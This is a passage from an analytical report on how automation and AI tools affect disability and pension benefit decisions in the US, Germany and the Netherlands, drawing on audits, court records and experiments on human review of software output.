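According to the register, caseworkers make the final decision. One participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which they do so, such as time pressure or having to write a justification whenever they disagree with Avola. The register also recorded that the city had assessed the system's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but the entry was only the word "yes". The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, and they could see from it that the city had no error rate, which the "yes" did not reveal. Where the form asked how the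 city measured errors, the answer was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached".

An ombudsman's researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Participants thought few ordinary citizens would file a freedom of information request for the missing documents. The study's sample was small and included no benefit claimants. De Troya and colleagues worked out how wrongful denials could happen but did not look for actual cases. They found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights.

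Registers probably help lawyers, journalists and ombudsmen more than they help claimants, who want to know what happened in their own case. To be useful to these experts, an entry would need the rules or a description of the model, the error rate, and how often caseworkers override the result. Idaho agreed in a partial settlement to let the public inspect and copy its budget formulas and the data behind them. An outside statistician can test the formula with that material, but not with a "yes" in a register. Writing an entry can also make an agency take stock of its systems and their risks.

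### Does a fresh hearing cure the first mistake?

An agency can reply that none of this matters much if the claimant gets a new hearing. An SSA judge reviews the whole case afresh, accepts new evidence and need not defer to the software's summary or the first caseworker's view. The 50% approval rate at hearings suggests that judges do not merely confirm earlier refusals. *Mathews* itself relied on the later hearing, and giving everyone a full hearing at the start would be wasteful when most people would not use it.

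Under section 41 of Germany's Social Code Book X, an authority can usually supply missing reasons, or a missing chance to respond, as late as the end of the last court stage that examines the facts. This avoids sending a correct decision back over a formality. It also lets an agency send out poor letters and repair only those that people challenge.

Delay is the most obvious objection. In 1976, claimants waited more than a year between losing benefits and receiving a hearing decision. The average times for reconsideration and a hearing in fiscal 2025 add up to 525 days, or about 17 months, which is longer than most people without other income can wait.

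Many claimants never appeal a refusal. If 1,000 people with good claims were refused and asked for reconsideration at SSA's general rate of about 46%, even a perfect appeal system would leave about 540 of them without the benefit. People with good claims may appeal more often than that, but a letter that doesn't give the real reason for refusal makes it harder for them to know their claims are good.

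The Idaho evidence shows how much work an appeal can take. A service coordinator described spending hours collecting documents and persuading witnesses to testify, and the hearing usually lasted another two to four hours. Most of her clients could not read the notice. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help with appeals. A programme manager told a lawyer she was "not aware that we do anything" to make sure that people with nobody to help them could appeal, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho.

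The state put the cut to Ledgerwood's hours on hold when he appealed, and he won in June 2016. He had lawyers, and his parents cared for him and could help with his case. His win restored his hours but left the algorithm in place for everyone else.

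## Who has to find missing evidence?

A fresh hearing can correct a refusal only if somebody brings in the evidence that the first caseworker lacked. In many benefit systems, the agency shares that task with the claimant because it has its own duty to investigate.

The duty to look for missing evidence applies whether a person or software makes the decision. A refusal can breach the duty even though a caseworker read the whole file, because the agency never asked for a report it knew existed. Software that checks a widow's claim against a complete marriage register may meet the duty with no person involved. A rule that reserves decisions for people therefore doesn't guarantee a thorough search for evidence.

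### What agencies must look for

In Germany, section 20 of Social Code Book X, in the text published by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, requires the authority to establish the facts on its own initiative. The authority chooses which inquiries to make and is not limited by the claimant's statements or requests for evidence. It must consider everything significant to the individual case, including anything that favours the claimant. It may not refuse to accept an application because it thinks the claim is hopeless. An online form that blocked a disability application after a "wrong" answer would seem to break that rule, even if a caseworker would later have refused the claim.

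US Social Security law is more specific. Before SSA refuses a disability claim, it must compile a complete medical history, normally covering at least the 12 months before the application. Agency staff told the National Academies workshop that SSA does not require claimants to supply medical evidence and will request it from any medical source they identify. SSA must make "every reasonable effort" to get this evidence, which means one request and, if no answer comes, one follow-up 10 to 20 days later. The source then has at least 10 more days to reply. Doctors and hospitals do not always answer in time, and *Medical Evidence Collection in Adult Social Security Disability Claims* (2022) has a section on identifying sources that habitually delay or fail to comply.

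Under the duty to assist in section 5103A of title 38 of the US Code, how hard VA must try to get a veteran's records depends on who holds them. VA must keep asking another federal body until it gets the records, or until it is reasonably certain that they do not exist or that further requests would be futile. For a private doctor's records, a first request and one follow-up are usually enough. VA must also tell the veteran which records it could not get, and arrange a medical examination if a compensation claim needs one. VA is therefore carrying out part of this duty when it uses software to judge whether Walter Dunn's folder contains enough evidence.

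The duty of careful preparation in Article 3:2 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires an authority to gather the necessary knowledge of the relevant facts and interests before it decides. If the authority relies on an adviser's investigation, Article 3:9 requires it to satisfy itself that the adviser worked carefully. Software is not an adviser in this sense, but the same reasoning suits the evidence summaries it produces. A caseworker who relies on one should have some reason to believe the search behind it was thorough.

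Claimants have obligations too:

| System | What the claimant must do | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| German social benefits | State the facts and evidence they know of, and attend an examination if another provision requires it | After a written warning and a deadline, the agency can refuse the benefit until they cooperate |
| SSA disability benefits | Submit or tell SSA about all the relevant evidence they know of, helpful or not | SSA may decide on an incomplete file |
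| VA compensation | Give enough detail to locate records, and consent to the release of private ones | VA may decide without those records |
| Dutch benefits | Supply the necessary information and documents that they can reasonably obtain | The agency may decline to process an incomplete application after giving them a chance to complete it |

If the facts remain unclear after a proper search, the claimant usually loses. The VA's rule is more generous, because the veteran wins when the evidence for and against is about equal. Robodebt differed from all of these rules because it made people disprove debts that nobody had investigated.

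### How software can narrow the search

A search tool covers only the systems it connects to. A large hospital's records may reach SSA through the electronic exchange in minutes, while a small practice takes weeks to send a fax. If software checks whether the evidence is sufficient as soon as the first batch arrives, it may pass the claim on before the practice has replied.

German agencies also have incomplete connections. In its draft *Gesetz zur Anpassung des Sechsten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch und anderer Gesetze* (2025), the federal labour ministry (BMAS) acknowledged that "once-only" retrieval was not yet possible in all suitable cases. Once-only retrieval means that an agency fetches evidence the state already holds instead of asking the citizen for it again. A claimant who assumes that the agency can fetch everything may stop sending documents.

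Sharing more data between agencies can still produce a one-sided search for evidence. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entlastung der Sozialverwaltung* (2026), a bill from the chamber that represents Germany's states, would let benefit agencies collect data from one another more freely and require regular automated checks on recipients, with no prior suspicion needed. The checks would look for other benefits, overlapping employment, investment income and retirement savings that no longer serve their purpose. These mostly reveal reasons to reduce or stop a payment. The same technology could look for missing contribution periods or unclaimed benefits. The bill would not change section 20, so agencies would still have to consider facts in the claimant's favour, but they would need to find those facts some other way.

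Summaries have a different weakness, because they describe only the documents in the file. VA's list of documents that its software could not review covers only those that reached the folder, and an audit found gaps even in VA's summaries of blood pressure evidence. A person or program can notice missing evidence only with some expectation of what the file should contain. For example, a referral ought to lead to a specialist's report, and a prescription for an antidepressant suggests that somebody made a diagnosis. Six months without an entry could mean that the patient recovered, lost her insurance or changed doctors.

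Misfiling can also end a search too early. Suppose a clinic answers SSA's request and the indexing software puts the report in another person's file. If the tracking system counts the request as answered, SSA sends no follow-up, and its log shows that it made every reasonable effort.

The summary may also affect what the caseworker asks. If the summary of Joan Petrak's records has headings for back pain, scans and medication, a caseworker who phones her will probably ask about lifting and walking. Her depression then doesn't come up, and the caseworker has no reason to arrange an examination. If a psychologist established that she had depression, SSA would have to consider it when assessing her capacity for work, even if it was not severe.

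### A specialist's report outside the file

In another version of Joan's case, the physiotherapist never wrote the note on page 640. Her strongest evidence is a report from a spine clinic across the river in Kentucky, where her family doctor referred her. The specialist found weakness in one leg and other signs of a compressed nerve, and wrote that she could stand for about two hours a day and lift ten pounds. Joan went only once and forgot to name the clinic on her application, and the clinic is not part of the electronic exchange.

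The software retrieves 1,000 pages from Joan's hospital and family doctor and summarises the findings accurately. The summary mentions the damaged discs, the painkillers and a visit at which she walked normally. It leaves out the referral, which is one line on page 212, because a referral is not a medical finding. The caseworker reads the summary and concludes that Joan can do light work.

For a 53-year-old who finished high school and has done only unskilled work, SSA's tables then give these results:

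| Evidence | Capacity for work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without the clinic's report | Light: standing for about six hours a day, lifting up to 20 pounds | Not disabled |
| With the report | Sedentary: standing for about two hours a day, lifting up to ten pounds | Disabled |

A person made the decision and every line of the summary was true, but Joan was still wrongly denied. If no one finds the report until her hearing, she will typically have waited about 17 months longer.

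A caseworker who saw page 212 could have phoned Joan and requested the report. It is debatable whether SSA had to do so. Joan never named the clinic, but SSA's duty to develop a complete medical history suggests that it should follow up a referral in its own file. A German pension insurer would have less excuse for not following up, because section 20 does not limit its inquiries to what the claimant mentions.

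German law also offers a late remedy, though a claimant who never learns that a report was missing has no reason to ask for it. Under section 44 of the same code, an authority that wrongly withheld a benefit because it had the facts wrong must withdraw the refusal, even after the appeal deadline, unless the refusal rests on information the claimant deliberately falsified or left incomplete. Back payments cover up to four years, counted from the start of the year in which the claimant asks. If an insurer wrongly refused a pension in early 2019 and the claimant asked for a correction in 2026, the payments would go back to January 2022, and the claimant would lose about three years of payments.

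### Does a person have to read the comment box?

Section 31a, the German rule that permits full automation, requires the authority to take account of significant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss. It does not state that a person has to read them.

In her doctoral dissertation, Machert argues that a matching rule in Germany's general administrative law presupposes the duty to investigate and does not restrict it. The word "significant" in the rule prevents any stray remark from forcing a case out of automation. She concludes that full automation suits only procedures whose decisive facts fit into an electronic form that the software can read. On that view, disability pensions are poorly suited to full automation, since no set of form fields can anticipate how an illness affects each person's work.

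Machert also notes that the general rule covers partly automated procedures. If section 31a does too, it protects many more disability claimants, because their cases normally go to a caseworker. An insurer whose software passed on the data fields but not the claimant's comments could then breach the rule even though a person made the decision.

A rules-based system cannot interpret free text, so comments that might matter have to go to a person. A language model could sort them first. Suppose 10,000 claims include 2,000 comments, of which 100 contain a significant fact. The model passes 95 of these to officials, along with 300 that contain none. Officials read 395 comments instead of 2,000, but the insurer overlooks five significant facts, and the law does not allow for a small error rate. A random check of 100 of the discarded comments would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding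 any of the five. Reading all 2,000 is safer and would take about 33 hours at one minute each.

An official who receives a comment need not handle the whole claim by hand. Ludwigs and Velling (2023), in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, explain that a case can return to the automatic process after an official has checked it, and still count as fully automated, provided the official changes nothing that affects the result. An official could dismiss "Thank you for your help" in seconds and let the software finish, but would keep the case if the comment disputed a wedding date. Ludwigs and Velling add that authorities can also send whole categories of cases to officials, and give refusals of favourable decisions as an example from practice.

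### Medical notes that AI wrote or altered

Evidence can disappear before it reaches the agency. Some doctors use ambient scribing, in which software drafts the note from the audio of a consultation. Other programs interpret scans or suggest diagnoses. SSA sponsored the April 2026 workshop on records that such systems create or modify.

The workshop's briefing book, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026), lists questions that SSA wanted speakers to discuss but does not answer them. They include what AI systems might leave out of the final record, how the systems handle handwritten and old notes, and which signs of error doctors look for in the output. SSA also wanted to know how people might use AI to commit disability fraud and how it might help detect it. The listed speakers included Ann Davis of Iowa's Disability Determination Services, on caseworkers'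 experiences with AI medical records, and Amanda Brewer, a physical therapist in Louisiana whose work covers ambient scribing and its effects on disability evaluations.

Small errors in a note can matter a lot to SSA, because a doctor's diagnosis or opinion cannot establish an impairment without clinical signs or laboratory findings. Suppose Joan's doctor never tests her reflexes, but the scribing software adds "reflexes normal" because most notes about back pain contain a line like that. Her file now includes evidence against her from an examination that did not happen. If the software instead added a weak reflex, that false finding could support a wrongful award. The software could also omit a real finding that the doctor mentioned aloud, leaving Joan without the sign that would have established her impairment.

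A caseworker has few reliable ways to notice a problem in an AI-written medical note. Warning signs would include a physical finding in the note of a telephone appointment, an identical paragraph at every visit while the medication changes, and a bad left leg that a later note records as a bad right leg. None of these proves that AI wrote the note, since doctors have long copied text from one visit to the next. A note that sounds accurate and has no contradictions may still omit something important.

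Whether the note is correct matters more than who or what drafted it. A caseworker who sees a contradiction can contact the doctor, ask the claimant what happened at the appointment or arrange an examination. Discounting every AI-drafted note would be unfair to patients, who rarely choose their doctor's software. If the doctor has checked it, such a note may even be fuller than one typed in a hurry. SSA would learn more from a label showing which passages the software drafted and whether the doctor changed them than from trying to detect AI by its style.

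### When software finds more than a caseworker

Caseworkers without software miss evidence too. At a minute a page, reading 1,000 pages takes almost 17 hours, and a caseworker with a full queue cannot spend that long on one claim. Many would have missed the referral on page 212 of Joan's records.

Software can read every page on the day it arrives. It could list all the doctors and clinics that the records mention, compare them with the sources of the documents in the file, and flag that Joan has a referral to a spine clinic but no report from it. A caseworker could then request the report straight away. If the caseworker follows up after 15 days and allows ten more days for a reply, the search ends on day 26 if the software spots the gap on day 1, compared with day 85 if the caseworker first spots it on day 60.

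Using software to find missing evidence can also lead to more useless requests. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 files lack an important report. Hurried caseworkers find 45 of the gaps. Software finds 120, or 75 more, but also flags 240 referrals that never produced a report, perhaps because the patient didn't go. Requesting records for all 240 would burden doctors, some of whom already reply late. Messaging claimants to ask whether they attended the appointment would rule out many of these referrals, though some claimants would not answer or would misremember.

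This kind of search still needs a clue in the records, and Joan's records contain no sign of her depression. A caseworker could learn of it by asking her an open question about her health, and would have more time to do so if software had already searched the 1,000 pages.

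## Do caseworkers catch the software's mistakes?

Caseworkers catch some of the software's mistakes, miss others and sometimes turn a correct result into a wrong one. Much of the evidence comes from experiments or from other fields, such as courts and child protection. The closest evidence from real benefit claims concerns VA's first attempt to summarise blood pressure records, in 2021 and 2022.

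### VA's first blood pressure summaries

In December 2021, VA began using software on claims from veterans who, like Walter Dunn, already received compensation for high blood pressure and wanted a higher rating. VA started with this condition because its rating criteria are objective. The software compiled a summary sheet of blood pressure readings and medications, a forerunner of today's evidence summaries. Each sheet carried a warning that the software had not searched every source and that the caseworker had to check the rest by hand.

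The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) describes two random samples of these claims. Inspectors drew the second after VA told them it had revised the search software.

| | December 2021 to May 2022 | June to September 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims completed | 97 | 86 | 183 |
| Claims inspected | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Defective summary sheets | 11 | 17 | 28 |
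| Wrong decisions | 8 | 8 | 16 |

With samples this small, the rise from 11 defective sheets to 17 could be chance, but there was no sign of improvement.

Some defects were easy to spot. One sheet presented oxygen levels as blood pressure readings and dated one reading 1902, decades before the veteran was born. Missing readings were harder to notice. In another claim, the sheet showed two readings, one of them high enough for an increased rating, but omitted a third from the same day's treatment records that was too low for an increase. VA bases the rating on the predominant, or most common, reading. The caseworker apparently looked only at the sheet and granted an increase that the evidence did not support. Caseworkers told the inspectors that there was a risk of deciding claims from the sheet alone, despite the warning.

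The inspectors blamed the 16 wrong decisions mainly on confusing guidance. In December 2021 a project leader had emailed staff that a single reading could be enough if it fitted the other evidence, but VA's manual required three readings when a doctor examined a veteran for such a claim. Caseworkers said they would decide an automated claim differently from an ordinary one. VA's national quality reviewers later rechecked 35 automated claims that rested on one reading and found that 27 needed correction. If the caseworkers were following their instructions, reading the file more carefully would not have prevented these errors.

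These figures do not show how often caseworkers caught a defective sheet. Only 16 decisions were wrong, so at least 12 of the 28 defective sheets ended in a correct decision. In those cases, the caseworker may have noticed the defect, or it may not have affected the rating.

The inspectors also had no comparison group of claims decided without the software. VA staff make many errors in other work too. The VA Office of Inspector General's *VBA Needs to Improve the Accuracy of Decisions for Total Disability* (2024) found processing errors in about three-quarters of claims from veterans too disabled to hold a job, and the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) found them in about a third of cases involving a reduced rating.

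In January 2023, VA offices agreed that these claims need three readings and that the software should reflect this. VA also adopted a plan to test automation in stages. The tool now covers far more conditions and relies more on structured data, so the early prototype's 27% error rate should not be applied to today's claims.

### Why VA's own checks found nothing

VA's quality staff reviewed the sheets for 167 of the 183 claims and reported that all were accurate, including sheets that the inspectors had found defective. Managers had known about accuracy problems since January 2022 but did not question the perfect score. One manager later suggested that the reviewers lacked expertise in automation. VA then hired a contractor, who examined 37 sheets and found errors on every one.

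VA checked the decisions themselves only through its ordinary quality review, which draws random samples from a much larger pool of claims. It happened to pick three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. If 27% of decisions are wrong, three random checks will find nothing 39% of the time:

*chance of finding no error = 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.39*

Ten checks would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one error. VA replied to the inspectors that there was no direct link between the software and the accuracy of decisions, and that its existing quality programmes would keep monitoring decisions. That reply is hard to reconcile with the claim with the missing third reading.

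### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure people's mistakes more cleanly than an audit can, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and for "selective adherence", or following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

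In the first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second experiment had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

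The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination.

People might trust algorithms and experts equally but still trust both too much, so these results do not show that people are good at rejecting bad advice. Selective adherence could make the outcomes of human review unequal even if the software makes the same number of mistakes for each group. Suppose it wrongly flags 100 immigrants and 100 other claimants for fraud. If caseworkers clear 40 of the immigrants and 60 of the others, they catch half the mistakes overall, but immigrants make up 60% of the people still wrongly flagged.

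Other research gives mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) similarly reports that cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less prone to automation bias than members of the public.

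The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI made fewer corrections. Benefit caseworkers are experts doing their own work, so they may resist bad advice better than online volunteers do. But they also have a queue to clear, which may discourage them from making corrections that take extra effort.

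#### Checking a language model's work

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on work that resembles benefit decisions. In a default judgment, a court rules against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Court staff in Los Angeles check each debt case file, about 55 pages long, against a list of legal requirements. They usually hear nothing from the person who would have to pay.

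The researchers trained 66 law students and gave each 12 cases. About half the students worked alone. The others saw the model's recommendation on each requirement, with links to passages in the original documents. On average, the students with the model were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 26% less time on each requirement. The model helped most when students had to search many pages for a fact. Errors about the debt balance, for example, fell by 62%.

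These students caught most of the model's mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone had judged correctly, but the gains from good recommendations outweighed these losses. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas court staff have about four minutes on average, so the experiment may not show how well people check the model in a real office.

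The way the software presents evidence also matters. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting passages in the original text cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work. If this holds for disability files, software that marks a physiotherapist's note on page 640 might help a caseworker more than a digest that paraphrases it, though neither helps if the software overlooks the note.

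Some information is hard for a language model to recognise. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, used language models on case notes from a Canadian child-welfare agency. The models could help track whether families were meeting preset goals, but missed developments that required a social worker's judgement to recognise, which were the cases where staff wanted help. In a disability claim, a blood pressure reading is similar to a preset goal, while signs that Joan Petrak could not keep up with a full working week would need more interpretation.

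### Child protection: better decisions with an algorithm

The strongest field evidence for combining people and software comes from a US child-protection agency. Its staff must decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they cannot visit every family. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) ran a randomised trial there with a sample of 4,681. For some families but not others, staff could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years.

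Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. Staff did not simply pick the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score saved them some searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed and the new allegation.

Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but these estimates were not statistically significant by the usual standard. Black children made up only about 4% of the sample. Teams with the tool did investigate Black children with low scores less often, a statistically significant difference, with no detectable offsetting rise in harm.

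Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the families had been chosen by the algorithm alone, and concluded that staff using the score did better. They could not test this directly because an algorithm-only group was neither legal nor practical.

The result may not carry over to pensions and disability benefits. About five people discussed each family, while a benefit caseworker often decides alone. The teams also had information the algorithm lacked, including the details of the new allegation. A caseworker who reads only a summary of Joan's medical records has less information about them than the software had.

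The decisions also have different purposes. The child-protection teams had to share out a limited number of visits, so a better ranking was useful even if some individual scores were wrong. But a pension agency can't refuse Joan because other claimants have stronger cases. The trial is more relevant to choosing which existing beneficiaries to review, where an agency has to set priorities.

### Overrides can be wrong too

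Caseworkers need to be able to override software, meaning depart from its output, because even simple calculators fail. The VA Office of Inspector General's *VBA's Special Monthly Compensation Calculator in the Veterans Benefits Management System* (2025) describes a tool that calculates extra payments for severely disabled veterans. For a veteran with very little sight in one eye and only light perception in the other, the tool showed that no extra payment was due. Accepting that result would have cost the veteran $1,153.65 a month. Other errors would have cost up to $4,170.59 a month.

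An older version of the calculator gave the right answer in every case the inspectors tried, so a caseworker who compared the two versions could have noticed the problem. The inspectors could not determine how often anyone did. VA disabled the faulty version in October 2024, 11 months after the inspectors received a complaint about it.

Caseworkers also override correct results. VA's rating software, which is rules-based, includes calculators and warnings that staff can bypass if they give a reason. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that staff made 50,800 overrides from April to September 2024:

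| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Unwarranted overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against rating the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | About 4,700 |
| Warning about limits on repeat examinations | 660 | About 480 |
| Calculator for the disability rating | 12,600 | None of the 24 inspected |
| Other warnings and calculators | 11,500 | None of the 22 inspected |

In about 4,700 other cases, the override was warranted but the caseworker's written reason was inadequate. One caseworker ignored a warning and used the same foot pain to support ratings for two conditions, which led to an overpayment of about $3,700. Another ordered an unnecessary repeat examination and continued a temporary 100% rating that should have fallen to 10%. This cost VA about $16,000 in overpayments, plus the price of the examination.

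The evidence on overrides of the rating calculator conflicts. The inspectors judged all 24 overrides in their random sample accurate, but a separate analysis by VA's own staff judged only about 64% accurate. If 64% were the true rate, the chance that all 24 would be accurate is about one in 45,000. That is too unlikely to be luck, so the two groups probably used different standards or looked at different kinds of override.

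Caseworkers had little chance to learn from their mistakes. VA had no published guidance on what counted as a valid reason for an override, and it had stopped routinely reviewing overrides in 2019. One office had more than 15,000 overrides awaiting review. Some staff told the inspectors they believed their overrides were accurate because nobody had corrected them.

#### When human review removes more errors than it adds

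Suppose software gives the wrong result in 5% of claims. Reviewers correct 40% of those errors, but they also spoil 1% of the correct results. The share that remains wrong is:

*(5% × 60%) + (95% × 1%) = 3% + 0.95% = 3.95%*

In 10,000 claims, the software makes 500 mistakes. Reviewers fix 200 of them and create 95 new ones, leaving 395. Counting only the 200 corrections would make the review look almost twice as effective as it was.

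Now suppose the agency improves the software until only 2% of its results are wrong, and the reviewers perform as before. They fix 80 of the 200 mistakes but wrongly change 98 of the 9,800 correct results. That leaves 218 errors, 18 more than if nobody had reviewed the results. Reviewers who see mostly correct results need to be very reluctant to change one without good evidence.

Review reduces the number of errors as long as more than half of the reviewers' changes are right. Overrides of the rating calculator would meet this condition even at VA's less favourable figure of 64%. But this counts all errors equally. If the 200 corrected mistakes were wrongful denials and the 95 new ones were wrongful awards, claimants would benefit more than they would from the same fall in total errors spread evenly across both types. If review instead corrected 200 wrongful awards and created 95 wrongful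 denials, it would save public money but harm those 95 claimants.

### Time, targets and blame

A reviewer can't catch a mistake without time to look for it. The Los Angeles court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues took a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment and found that the court had granted all of them, including six with defects serious enough to require refusal. The staff had no AI, so automation bias can't explain the result.

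Software can make this kind of shallow review look more thorough. Suppose a VA caseworker has to finish 12 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves 40 minutes for each. The summary of Walter Dunn's records lists 30 blood pressure readings, and checking each link takes 20 seconds, so the caseworker can verify the entire summary in ten minutes. Searching the rest of Dunn's records for a reading the summary missed would take an hour, so the caseworker doesn't do it. If managers then raise the target to 20 claims a day because the software saves time, the caseworker has only 24 minutes for each.

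Overriding the software usually takes longer than accepting its result. To override VA's rating calculator, a caseworker has to choose a reason from a list and type a justification, while accepting its result requires neither. The written justification helps auditors and may discourage careless overrides. But the extra work also gives a busy caseworker a reason to accept a doubtful result, as the experiment with 2,784 people would suggest.

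Blame can have the same effect. Caseworkers who accept a wrong result can blame the software, but they have no such excuse if they override a correct one. If supervisors question only the overrides, staff will learn to agree with the software, even if the agency tells them to use their own judgement.

Quality reviewers come under pressure too. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Deficiencies in the Quality Review Team Program* (2020) examined 870 quality reviews in which caseworkers had contested the errors found in their work. In 430 of them, regional managers had wrongly overturned the reviewer's finding, which would leave fewer errors on record than reviewers found.

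### Does human oversight legitimise bad software?

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments rely on human oversight as a safeguard even though it mostly does not work. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies: 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

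Green first cites evidence that people often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones. US judges, for example, frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

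The reviewer's role is also contradictory. An agency adopts an algorithm because it makes better predictions than its staff, then asks the same staff to detect its bad predictions. Green finds similar confusion in a Wisconsin court ruling that let judges consult risk scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. A score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and the judge may not notice when it does.

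He concludes that a promise of human oversight makes faulty software easier to adopt and shifts the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a bad investigation. The detectives had been careless, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to use a system that the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

VA's blood pressure project is an example closer to benefits. In December 2022, after the inspectors had reported defective sheets, VA's lawyers advised that relying on one reading carried minimal legal risk because caseworkers had to review all the evidence meticulously, whatever the sheet contained. The lawyers treated this duty as a safeguard against the software's mistakes, but the inspectors had already found that the caseworkers' decisions were often wrong. According to a later VA medical opinion, one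 reading was not enough.

One could reply to Green that newer evidence is more encouraging. The child-protection staff and the law students both did better with software than without it, and experts seem less prone to automation bias when they do their own work. Green himself cites a study in which child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a different tool. He also accepts that better design could help, for instance by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. These results weaken any claim that human review must fail, but they do not show that a particular agency's review works.

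Laux and Ruschemeier attribute automation bias partly to the design of the software and the organisation that uses it. On this view, poor review is partly a management failure that an agency can correct, and telling caseworkers to be aware of the bias is not enough. This supports Green's objection to leaving responsibility with front-line staff.

Much of Green's evidence involves predictions that a judge can't check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. But many benefit questions can be answered from the records. A caseworker can compare a wedding date with the certificate in seconds, and checking a linked blood pressure reading is easier than finding it. Green's argument applies more strongly to a fraud risk score, because the caseworker can't use the file to check whether a 7% probability is correct.

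## Has AI made benefit decisions faster or more accurate?

US agencies decide disability claims faster than they did at the start of 2025. Software that gathers evidence has probably helped at VA, though the department also hired staff, required overtime and enforced production targets. It is less clear whether AI has made decisions more accurate. VA's published accuracy rate has risen since 2024, but it was even higher before VA introduced its main tool.

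### Shorter waits at VA

VA took an average of 141 days to complete a disability claim in January 2025 and 81 days by April 2026, according to Government Executive. U.S. Medicine gives a later figure of 77 days. The backlog, which VA defines as claims pending for at least 125 days, fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to around 70,000 in the summer of 2026, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026).

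VA's main tool, Automated Decision Support, speeds up work on the evidence. Former VA official Paul Shute told The War Horse that this work took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. That would be about 121 of the 141 days, so software that finds records or orders an examination weeks earlier could account for a good part of the 60-day fall.

The timing fits less well with the idea that the tool sped up decisions. VA had extended the tool to every condition in the PACT Act by December 2022, yet the backlog kept growing until early 2024. It might have grown even more without the tool, because the law made millions of veterans newly eligible. The number of pending claims then fell by nearly half before January 2025, as new caseworkers finished their training.

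Several other things changed:

- VA added 7,300 caseworkers after the PACT Act, an increase of more than half. It has lost 2,400 since January 2025.
- It raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month in 2025, with a break that autumn.
- Staff must now spend 80% of their working hours in a year actively on cases. Those who miss this or their production target can lose their jobs.
- VA refused 35% of claims in fiscal year 2024 and 39% in the last quarter of 2025.

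Overtime may have done little more than make up for the hours lost with departing staff. A caseworker who adds 25 hours to a 160-hour month works 16% longer, but VA has lost roughly one caseworker in nine. If so, VA sped up mostly by completing more claims per hour. Software could explain that, but so could more experienced recruits, pressure from managers or less careful reading.

The refusals are a reason to take the last possibility seriously. In the final three months of 2025, VA completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same period two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer, according to internal data obtained by NOTUS. Veterans with the strongest cases under the new law may have applied first, so the drop in grants does not prove that VA refused valid claims.

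A refusal can also make waiting times look shorter than they are. Suppose VA refuses Walter Dunn's claim after 80 days, and he wins on review 100 days later. He has waited 180 days, but VA records the claim as completed in 80. Employees told NOTUS that an appeal resets the clock this way. The number of pending "higher-level reviews", in which VA looks at a claim again before it reaches the appeals board, has doubled since January 2025.

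Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54, sent VA a doctor's note linking more of his health problems to his service. VA refused the claim again within days, and documents seen by NOTUS show that the caseworker had not assessed the new evidence. The quick refusal lowers VA's average processing time, but Rushing now has to wait for another review.

### A shorter queue at Social Security

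SSA says its pending disability claims fell from 1.27 million to 830,000 over 20 months. Over the same period, fewer people applied, staff worked overtime, and SSA moved work between offices.

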